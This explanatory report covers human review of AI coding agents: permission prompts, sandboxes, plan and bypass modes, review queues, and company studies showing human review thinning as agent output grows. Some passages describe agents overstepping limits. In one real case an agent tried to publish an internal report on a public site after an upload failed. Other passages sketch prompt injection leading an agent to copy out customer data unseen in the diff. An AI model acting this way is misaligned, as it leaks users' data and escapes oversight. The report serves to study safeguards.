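# Human review of AI-generated code and plans: overload, fatigue and skipped permissions

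## What does a person check when an AI agent writes the code?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it goes into use. Programmers have done this in some form for about fifty years, and for nearly all of that time the author was a person. Now the author is often an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

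Agents can write code, draw up plans and ask for permission faster than anyone can read what they produce. Much of that work still goes through human review before it reaches the software people use, so it matters what the reviewer checks. Following one small job from start to finish shows when a person has the chance to check the agent's work.

### From a request to merged code

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to add a password-reset page. A customer who forgets their password enters an email address, receives a link containing a one-time code (a token), and uses it to choose a new password. The details of this process matter more than the page itself, because if the token never expires, anyone who finds an old reset email could use it to get into the customer's account.

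The developer can begin in plan mode, where the agent writes a plan and waits for approval before changing anything. In this mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files and runs exploratory commands but does not edit the source. For the reset page, it might propose a form, a database table for the tokens, a one-hour expiry and a call to the shop's email service. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent continue, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with corrections. The developer can also edit the plan in a text editor, where adding one line fixes a missing expiry.

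Once the work starts, the agent needs to create files, install a package, alter the database and run the tests. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Developers can reduce the number of prompts with an allow rule, a saved setting that approves a class of commands in advance, such as everything that runs the test suite. They can also use bypass mode, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, apart from a few exceptions such as deleting the home directory. Anthropic tells users to keep bypass mode, set with the command-line flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, to isolated environments without internet access.

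Many developers now see few permission prompts even without changing any settings. In current versions of Claude Code, a new interactive session normally starts with a permission classifier, an AI model that decides, in place of the user, whether an agent's action may run. The developer adding the reset page might not learn about the database change until after it has happened.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, regardless of who approved them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes sandboxing and approval as separate layers in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex has no network access and can typically touch only the folder it is working in. Carelessly approving a command is less risky if the command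 runs inside the sandbox than if it runs outside. Codex's "full access" setting, as OpenAI defines it, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

These settings sometimes interact in ways a user wouldn't expect. In an interactive terminal session where bypass mode is available, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's block on editing. The agent is still instructed to plan without editing files, but if it tries an edit anyway, the edit goes through, so the plan checkpoint depends on the agent following its instructions.

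When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request (PR), a set of proposed code changes submitted for approval before it joins the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a reviewer finds a description and discussion there, along with the branch's history, the results of automated tests, and the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. The reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines and asks for changes, and the agent revises the code. Eventually someone approves the PR and merges it.

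According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, a developer who asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for work cannot supply one of them. Another reviewer must approve the work. This makes the review more independent, because the person who requested the work is poorly placed to be the only one who checks it.

### What review was for before agents

Formal review began as a meeting. Fagan (1976) described IBM's procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester each studied the material alone, then met for no more than two hours at a time, because most teams found fewer errors after that. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the program aloud at about 150 lines an hour. The meeting was only for finding errors, not for redesigning the program or looking for fixes.

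Fagan put the whole process at 90 to 100 person-hours for systems programming, enough at his rates to inspect roughly a thousand lines. On one program at an insurance company, design and code inspections caught 82% of all the errors found by inspection, in testing or during the first six months of use. Fagan's teams inspected the design before anyone wrote code from it because he estimated that an early correction cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a late one. The same reasoning supports reading an agent's plan before it writes code, though late corrections cost less than they did in 1976 if an agent can rewrite the code in minutes.

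Few organisations kept holding the meetings. Open-source projects sent proposed changes round by email until the late 2000s, when web tools and pull requests took over. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a light process at Google, based on logs of 9 million changes made between 2014 and 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and got through review in under four hours. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing, and the median reviewer handled four changes a week. Google's tool suggested reviewers who had recently edited or reviewed the same files. So when AI agents began writing code, the existing review process was built around small changes, read by a colleague who already knew that part of the code.

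Finding defects was only part of the purpose of code review. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing. Finding defects came first for 44%, and improving the code (readability, consistency, removing dead code) came first for 39%. Smaller groups ranked finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes or sharing ownership of the code first. At Google, the early employee who introduced review told Sadowski and colleagues that the main reason had been to force developers to write code that other developers could understand.

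Few code review comments are about bugs. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Five of the 570 were about security. The reviewers they interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. At Google, 44 engineers were asked about a recent change of theirs, and two said the comments had found a bug.

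Code review missed a lot even before agents came along, so it would be wrong to compare the present with a past in which colleagues caught everything. Counting comments slightly understates the value of review, because an author who knows that a colleague will read the code has a reason to write it better, and that effect leaves no comment. One Microsoft manager thought this discipline mattered more than the results of the review. It is unclear how much of it carries over when the author is a model.

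The other purposes of review, such as sharing knowledge and teaching junior engineers, have a similar problem. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) argues that handing review to machines would look inevitable if it existed only to find defects, but that the case is much less clear once these purposes count too. When one person wrote a password-reset page and another reviewed it, at least two people knew how its tokens worked. If an agent writes the page, the reviewer may be the first person to understand the tokens, and nobody will understand them if the reviewer only skims the code.

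*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large multinational software company. Of the 322 who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 71% agreed that it had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Half found review less valuable than before for learning new ways to code. More agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss the design with them less in advance, so questions that a plan could have settled come up in the finished pull request.

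### The code and the actions that produced it

A reviewer can check the code by reading every line of a diff, but the actions the agent took while writing it are a separate thing to check. Wu and colleagues point out that running a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

In the shop example, to confirm that reset emails go out, the agent might find the key to the live email service in a settings file and send a test message to every customer. Or it might empty a table in the real database so that its tests run cleanly. If it then writes a sound reset page, the reviewer sees good code in the PR and approves it, with nothing on the screen to show what the agent did earlier.

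That case is invented, but a similar one did happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The permission classifier stopped it. If the agent had published the report, the leak would not have appeared in any diff.

A developer could also watch closely as the agent creates a few files, edits others and runs the tests, and find no action to refuse. The page would still have a security flaw if the agent never wrote the code that makes tokens expire. No single command reveals that omission, so someone has to read the whole change with an idea of what it should include.

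Many projects on GitHub use workflows, scripts that run automatically when code changes and that may hold passwords and keys. If an agent's pull request alters a workflow, the altered code can run before anyone merges it. By default, GitHub therefore waits for a person to press a button before running workflows on Copilot's changes, and it advises reviewers to be especially alert to edits in the workflow folder. But this wait slows the agent down, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes it.

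In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how carefully they reviewed their agents' code and actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The 61% includes anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without a close look, so it counts a developer who barely checks web lookups but studies every deletion. The shares for individual types were lower, at 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. The figures are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative. Even so, 21% is a high share when the files can contain secrets.

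One encouraging exception was that developers who inspected diffs were less likely than others to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The habit of looking at concrete changes may carry over to approvals, or the same cautious people may do both. A survey can't establish which. Far more developers inspected diffs (56%) than logged or audited agent actions (20%).

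### What an approval is worth

Human approval is one of the most common safeguards for AI agents. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a Linux distribution, require human review of every pull request. Anthropic builds a version of this requirement into Claude Code, whose classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own. By contrast, the company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

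All such rules can confirm that someone approved a change, but not that they looked at it. That has mostly been tolerable for ordinary software quality, since missed bugs tend to surface later and get fixed. The gap is more serious for AI safety, where approval is meant to catch an agent that has misread the task, taken a reckless shortcut, or followed hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection). An agent hijacked in that way could copy out the shop's customer list and still deliver a flawless reset page. Reading the diff would not prevent this, and a person could stop it only by reading the command at the permission prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, so how carefully people check before approving probably depends a great deal on which of the two they are reviewing.

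Increasingly, approval need not come from a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to allow actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a similar feature for finished code, off by default, that administrators can switch on so that an AI reviewer's approval counts towards the number a project requires. Where it is on, anyone who cites "required approvals" in a safety argument has to specify whose approvals they were, and a project that keeps no log of its agents' actions will struggle to show that anyone examined those actions.

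## Why can agents produce more than people can review?

One reason to let an AI model give approvals is that people run out of time to give them. For most of its history, code review kept pace with code writing without anyone planning it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to senior engineers being able to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before. A developer can also run several agents at once but can read only one diff at a time.

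Reading already took up most of a programmer's day, though. In a 2008 passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Robert C. Martin put the ratio of reading time to writing time at "well over 10 to 1", because adding to a program means reading the old code around it. A developer writing the shop's password-reset page by hand would have read the login code first and could have answered a reviewer's questions about it. When an agent writes the page, the agent does that reading and the developer may skip it. So some of the time agents appear to save has to be spent later, at review, if anyone is going to understand the change.

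### How much time faster writing saves

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that speeding up one step can do for a whole job. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time between a request and the release of the finished change. If agents write ten times faster, delivery becomes about 1.37 times faster, or 1/(0.7 + 0.03). Even if writing becomes instant, delivery is only about 1.43 times faster, or 1/0.7, so a change that used to take ten days still takes seven.

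This assumes the other steps take as long as they did before. Suppose review took two of the seven remaining days. If the agent's change is larger or harder to follow, and review now takes five days, the total is back to ten. Agents can also shorten the other steps, because they run tests and track down bugs as well as write code. If they removed 60% of the original time, delivery would be 2.5 times faster. The 30% is only an illustration, and a team would have to measure its own share.

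Amdahl's law models a single change from start to finish, but it doesn't account for the queue that forms when five agents each submit a change to the same reviewer on the same afternoon.

### How a review queue fills up

The simplest queue model gives the average time W that a PR spends waiting and under review:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are in PRs per working day. For a team that can review ten a day, the results are:

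| PRs arriving per day | Average time to get through review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | never settles | never settles |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day, or about 19%, makes the delay four times as long. On some days 13 PRs arrive, or one takes all morning to review, and the team needs quieter days to catch up. At 9.5 arrivals a day there is little quiet time left, and at 10 there is none. At 12 a day the backlog grows by two PRs a day, reaching 40 after 20 working days.

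When arrivals are close to capacity, a small increase in capacity shortens turnaround a lot. With 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 a day cuts the average turnaround from two days to two-thirds of a day. But if agents double arrivals from 8 to 16 a day, the team needs a capacity of 18 to keep its half-day turnaround.

The formula treats the team as one reviewer who takes PRs in order and never abandons one. It assumes that PRs arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly around a steady average (following an exponential distribution). Real review violates most of these assumptions. A developer who starts a batch of agents before lunch may submit all the resulting PRs at two o'clock, and such bursts make waits longer than the formula predicts. Reviewers also send PRs back. If one review in five ends with a request for changes, each PR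 needs 1.25 reviews on average, so 8 new PRs a day require 10 reviews a day and the team has no spare capacity.

When the review queue gets long, people skim or merge without waiting for review, so the queue shrinks even though nobody has done more checking. Osmani cites company data in which the number of PRs merged without review rose by 31%. A short queue is therefore weak evidence that a team is keeping up.

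Some evidence from public projects, however, suggests that human review of agents' work has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of merged agent PRs in their GitHub sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for PRs written by people. But for 40% of agent PRs, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 22% for human PRs. Whether agents' work appears to get better or worse independent review than people's work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. The figures also end before agent PRs grew fastest, so they can't show whether the improvement lasted.

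### Why more reviewers are hard to find

A team can't simply bring in reviewers from elsewhere, because judging a change requires knowing the code around it. Someone reviewing the password-reset page should check whether a reset logs out anyone already signed in to the account, such as a thief who stole the old password. A reviewer who has never seen how the shop handles logins may not think to check this. The software consultancy Scott Logic warns that teams that rubber-stamp agents' code lose this kind of knowledge, so review capacity could shrink as demand for it grows.

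Reviewers could once fill some gaps in their understanding by asking the author. The Next Web's *Cursor Origin is on by default for paid users* argues that the review queue becomes "a scheduling problem" once software writes a large share of the changes, because no author can explain what they meant. The developer who gave the instructions may know why the shop wanted a reset page but not why the code deletes old tokens before creating new ones. The agent can offer an explanation, but it may be a reconstruction if nobody saved the original session. Kubernetes, a large open-source project, deals with this by making contributors responsible for what they submit. According to Schmalbach, a software developer, its guidance requires them to test and understand AI-assisted changes and answer review comments themselves, and a maintainer can close the PR if they can't.

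Agents' code also tends to look finished whether or not it is right. In human-written code, messy formatting or a half-written test was often a sign of carelessness elsewhere. Scott Logic points out that an agent can produce clean-looking code with faulty access controls, and tests that confirm the same mistaken logic. If the agent's code doesn't make reset tokens expire, its tests probably don't check for expiry either, so they all pass.

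AI-assisted code isn't uniformly polished. Osmani cites a December 2025 comparison by CodeRabbit of 470 open-source PRs. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted changes as in the human ones, and logic and correctness problems were about 75% more common. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest because it sells AI code review, and the figures are a year old, so newer models may do better.

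Agents have also removed a filter on open-source contributions. Writing a change used to take a stranger an evening or a weekend, which discouraged people who weren't serious. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents about how software projects and companies are responding to agents, and 35 of them mentioned a shortage of review capacity. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Projects' policies are better evidence. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes PRs from people no maintainer has vouched for, on the grounds that agents have removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on poor contributions. OpenAI's Codex repository accepts no outside code, because its maintainers can easily get Codex to write whatever they need. When code is that easy to produce, reviewing a stranger's contribution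 may take a project more time than the contribution saves.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a milder version that caps how many PRs an outsider can have open at once in a project. In the queue model, all of these policies reduce arrivals without changing capacity.

### When checking is cheap

Some changes take far less time to check than to write. If an agent says it made a search page twice as fast, a developer can time it. If it renames a function across 200 files, the diff is large, but in many programming languages the compiler will catch any place it missed. An automated test can check in about a second, every time the code changes, that a password-reset page rejects an expired token. But the test has to come from someone who knows what the page should do, and agreeing on that can take longer than writing the page.

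Checking less is also reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo. If the shop rewords a button and customers are confused, someone can restore the old wording in minutes. Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on what breaks if the change is wrong, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. By that standard, a solo developer with no users can rely mostly on tests, but a team running a ten-year-old business system can't. But undoing a change restores only the code. If the reset page let someone into a customer's account, reverting it the next day wouldn't get the customer's data back.

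Scott Logic recommends splitting large features into small PRs, each building on the last. Each PR is then easier to follow and reverse, but reviewers still have to read about the same number of lines. The firm also warns that approving PRs faster may only move the queue to testing or deployment, in which case customers get the feature no sooner.

### How much agents now produce

The number of PRs opened by agents is growing so fast that published figures go out of date within months. Treude and Baltes cite a report that agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month on GitHub in June 2026. GitHub's Mario Rodriguez gave the same number for March, which is probably the right date, in an interview with the AI newsletter Turing Post. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's annual Octoverse report, reports that agents started 110 million PRs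 in September, about six times the March count. Their share of all PRs rose from 17% to over 40% in those six months.

An outside count is lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which samples public projects, found an agent's mark on 21% of PRs up to the end of October. Private projects and agents that leave no visible mark might explain some of the difference. Neither count measures how many of these PRs needed a second person's review, and many probably belong to personal projects that only the owner would ever look at.

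Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that the average daily code contributed by each of its own engineers in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Montoro (2026) in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. The company's figure for the second quarter was eight times, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Output may have grown more than fivefold in a quarter, but the two figures may also count different things. The earlier figure covers code that engineers ship, while the later one covers "contributions", which the filing does not define. It is also unclear how much of the contributed code reaches customers without human edits.

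The share of code attributed to AI can vary greatly depending on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that engineers merged, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away.

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful output. A good programmer may delete 500 lines to solve a problem that a worse one would solve by adding 2,000, and code that an agent writes and then rewrites counts twice. Osmani cites data from GitClear, a company that analyses code, showing that developers who use AI daily produce about four times as much code as non-users but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier. These figures have different baselines, so they don't support his conclusion that four times the code brings a tenth more value. The first may be inflated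 because stronger developers may be more likely to use AI daily, and the second may understate the gain because some daily users may already have been using AI the year before. Still, a 12% gain is much smaller than the volume of code would suggest.

Lines of code are a somewhat better guide to the burden on reviewers, who have to read them whether or not they are useful. Developers who write less code can spend more time reviewing, which could absorb a good deal of extra code. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers at Google spent three hours a week on review. If that time grew in proportion to the code, eight times as much code would take 24 hours a week, which is possible for someone who hardly writes code any more. Forty-five times as much would take 135 hours, more than three full working weeks. Anthropic's engineers may not have started from three hours, but from any plausible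 starting point the reviewing would not fit into a working week. Either people never closely read most of the additional code, or they read it many times faster than Google's reviewers did. The filing lists code review among the jobs that Claude now helps with.

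## How large is the review gap in companies, and what gives way?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of PRs each of them merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the results using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. It found that the company met its goal but its reviewers could not keep up.

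### One company's "2×" mandate

The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, sells a customer support platform. It has several hundred engineers, and the oldest part of its code dates from 2012. It paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, without limiting how many people used them or how much. Few companies have conditions this favorable to AI coding, so He and colleagues treat the gains they found as an upper bound.

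The company took ten months to reach the target. Active developers averaged 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of PRs to AI, based on its own labels. The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not raising their counts by splitting work into smaller PRs. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in PRs.

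Some of the increase might have happened without AI, since the target put pressure on everyone. To separate the effect of AI from that of the target, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 PRs a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, developers whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. If the first developer's PRs would also have risen 10% without AI, the estimated effect of AI is 1.30/1.10, or about 18% more PRs. The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months. This let the researchers make the comparison at many dates, so one unusual month was less likely to distort the estimate.

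Their preferred version fits this equation:

log(PRs_it) = α_i + γ_t + β × Adopted_it + ε_it

PRs_it is the number of PRs that developer i opened in month t. α_i accounts for lasting differences between developers, and γ_t accounts for anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday. Adopted_it is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β was 0.201, which means about 22% more PRs in months with AI use (e^0.201 ≈ 1.22).

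That figure averages over people who had barely started using AI and people who used it all day. When the researchers separated the two, starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain reached about 46% at the level of use seen in April 2026. The 46% estimate is less certain because productive developers may use AI more.

The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat relative to their colleagues' in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But by early 2026 hardly any non-adopters were left for comparison. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output across the company by between 1.5 and the full 2.09, depending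 on how much of the rise shared by all developers was also due to AI.

### Where the extra PRs went

This design can't show how AI changed review, because every developer got automated reviewers at about the same time, around the date of the mandate. The review figures are before-and-after counts, and other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

The company's PR volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many PRs per reviewer. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

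He and colleagues also separated substantive reviews, which include at least one comment written by a person, from silent approvals, which carry none. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of PRs to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. Since the total had tripled, the picture changes somewhat when the shares are turned into numbers. For every 100 PRs the company handled before, it later handled 310, divided roughly like this:

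| What people did with the PR | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

After the agents arrived, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests (PRs) than before, but they also let through nine times as many without any human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three PRs a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and that the company was already using most of it before the agents arrived.

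A reviewer who approves a PR without comment may still have read the code. They may have had nothing to add to a two-line fix, or an AI reviewer may have already raised the points they would have made. But the typical PR had become longer, so it's harder to believe that so many more PRs needed no comment.

During 2025, the time from a PR's first commit (a saved set of changes) to its merge kept rising at the company, until the slowest tenth of PRs took more than about 66 hours. That threshold fell in early 2026, mainly because more PRs were bypassing substantive human review. PRs that a person commented on still took longer than before the surge. Their threshold rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

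AI-written PRs were also slower to review than others. He and colleagues compared PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, PRs labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the researchers doubt that rework caused the delay. The labelled changes might also have been harder to understand for reasons other than size.

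### What happened at 655 other firms

A company with an official target and an unlimited AI budget may not be typical. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) study a much broader sample, drawn from customers of Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do. They also use staggered difference-in-differences, but compare firms rather than developers. A firm's adoption date depends partly on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, and Chen and Stratton argue that these delays have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. Not everyone at an adopting firm uses the tools, so the firm-level estimates should be lower than the effect on a developer who does.

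Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, and Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The revised version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more PRs. Finished work rose by only 13.7%, and that estimate is of borderline statistical significance. Chen and Stratton measure finished work by resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking tool, and count an issue as resolved once the code is running in production.

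These estimates are still changing. In the August version, with data up to March, lines of code rose 30% and the increase in finished issues was too small to distinguish from zero. Agents improved over the following months, which may explain some of the difference, but the set of firms also changed.

The time between submitting a PR and getting it approved rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. (Two parts can't both grow faster than their total, so the three estimates presumably come from slightly different sets of PRs.) Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

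The firms also moved people's time towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The rise in review labour nearly matches the 44% increase in lines of code, so if both figures are about right, reviewers spent about as much time on each line as before. That is better than at the mandate company, but it suggests that reviewers kept up with the extra code without reading it much more carefully.

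Reviewers need to know the surrounding code, which limits whom a firm can move to review. At the 655 firms, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff gives 17.2% as the figure for reviewers picked at random, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews done by everyone else.

The gap between 35.7% more PRs and 13.7% more finished work is a poor measure of how many faults reviewers stopped. Woodruff takes it as a sign that review is working, with people catching bad code and sending it back. The August version offers some support for this, as a larger share of code changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. But a developer who revises a PR can usually still merge it. Some of the extra PRs could also be small clean-ups for which nobody had opened an issue, or several attempts at the same task.

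Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These increases are equivalent to growth of about 10% and about 35% a year. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they extend a model fitted to a few years of fast-changing tools, but the gap between the two scenarios is a strong reason for firms to speed up review.

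Woodruff worries that a firm can speed up review either by using smaller changes and better tests, so that people understand each change sooner, or by letting an AI model approve more PRs on its own. Time to approval falls in both cases, so a manager watching only that number couldn't tell them apart. The simulated gains also assume that faster review remains effective, which depends on the quality of automated review.

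### From lines of code to released software

Finished work can be measured by Jira issues or by software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's internal data to find out when each began using AI. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. A match from the same year would have been less reliable because many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately.

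The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, the estimated increases were:

| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

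Most of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 happens before review begins, so slow reviewers can't account for all of it. The multiple falls about sevenfold between lines of code and PRs, and about twofold between PRs and releases. Some of the early drop probably reflects wordier code, or code that agents wrote and then replaced. Public GitHub also includes many projects with a single developer and no one else to review the code. For projects with reviewers, the early drop is itself a problem, because it implies that the average PR has several times as many lines to read.

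Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without extra human effort to match. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights (for illustration), the standard formula is

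output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI produces and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and even unlimited AI output can't push it any further. Doubling both A and H doubles output. In this model, a company with plenty of AI-written code gains very little from more of it, and a lot from anything that makes its people's time go further.

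The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where formal review may work quite differently. There are also obstacles after review. New apps have become more common in three of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of newly launched apps has not risen in any of them.

Companies that sell engineering tools report similar patterns, though their figures deserve more caution. Dubach cites data from Faros AI, an engineering analytics company, on more than 10,000 developers in June 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more PRs, and had 91% longer review times and 9% more bugs. The heavy users may have differed from the other teams in ways unrelated to AI. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, on 28 million runs of its service. Activity on work in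 progress was very high, while the amount of code passing through the main version of the software was flat or falling.

The vendor evidence is mixed. In a post about an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, Jellyfish reported PRs moving through its customers' systems faster, but the November results for agents, from the same company's data, show approval taking much longer. Perhaps the earlier AI assistants, which mostly suggested code as a developer typed, sped up each PR without producing enough extra code to fill the review queue.

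### Does review get thinner or deeper?

Two days before summarising the Harvard results, Woodruff wrote that most teams that receive large amounts of AI-written code end up rubber-stamping it. Woodruff withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton, because reviewers at the 655 firms were taking longer and commenting more. But at the mandate company, the share of PRs with a human comment fell by almost half. The difference has several possible explanations, and the data can be used to partly test each one.

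Chen and Stratton report comments per change, while He and colleagues report the share of PRs with any human comment, and these can move in opposite directions. Suppose that out of every ten PRs, reviewers used to leave three comments on each of four, and now leave eight comments on each of two. Average comments per PR would rise by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6, while the share of PRs with any comment would halve, from 40% to 20%.

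Something like this seems to have happened at the mandate company. In He and colleagues' analysis of each developer's PRs, the average number of review comments (plus one, for technical reasons) was about 40% higher after the mandate, close to Chen and Stratton's 38.6%. The 40% covers the whole period since the mandate, including months before human review fell to its lowest level, so the two trends don't match exactly in time. Still, a researcher who looked only at average comments would probably have counted the company among the firms where review got deeper.

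If the 38.6% increase in comments includes those by AI reviewers, human comments rose by less than that. Chen and Stratton found that 79.1% of their firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. At the mandate company, AI reviewers wrote about half of all comments, and He and colleagues excluded those comments.

Review took longer at the 655 firms, and also at the mandate company until it began letting more PRs bypass its reviewers. In both cases, review time is a poor measure of depth, because GitHub records when people comment or approve but not how long they spend reading. A PR that a reviewer opens on Monday, forgets and approves on Wednesday counts as a two-day review.

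The amount of extra code also matters. PRs rose by 35.7% at the average adopting firm and by 210% at the mandate company. A firm can absorb a third more PRs by moving some developers' time from writing to reviewing, as the 655 firms seem to have done, but it is much harder to absorb triple the number that way. The mandate company's history fits this explanation. Its review queue first got slower, as at the other firms, and human coverage then fell as volume kept growing. If that sequence is typical, many of the 655 firms may be at an earlier stage.

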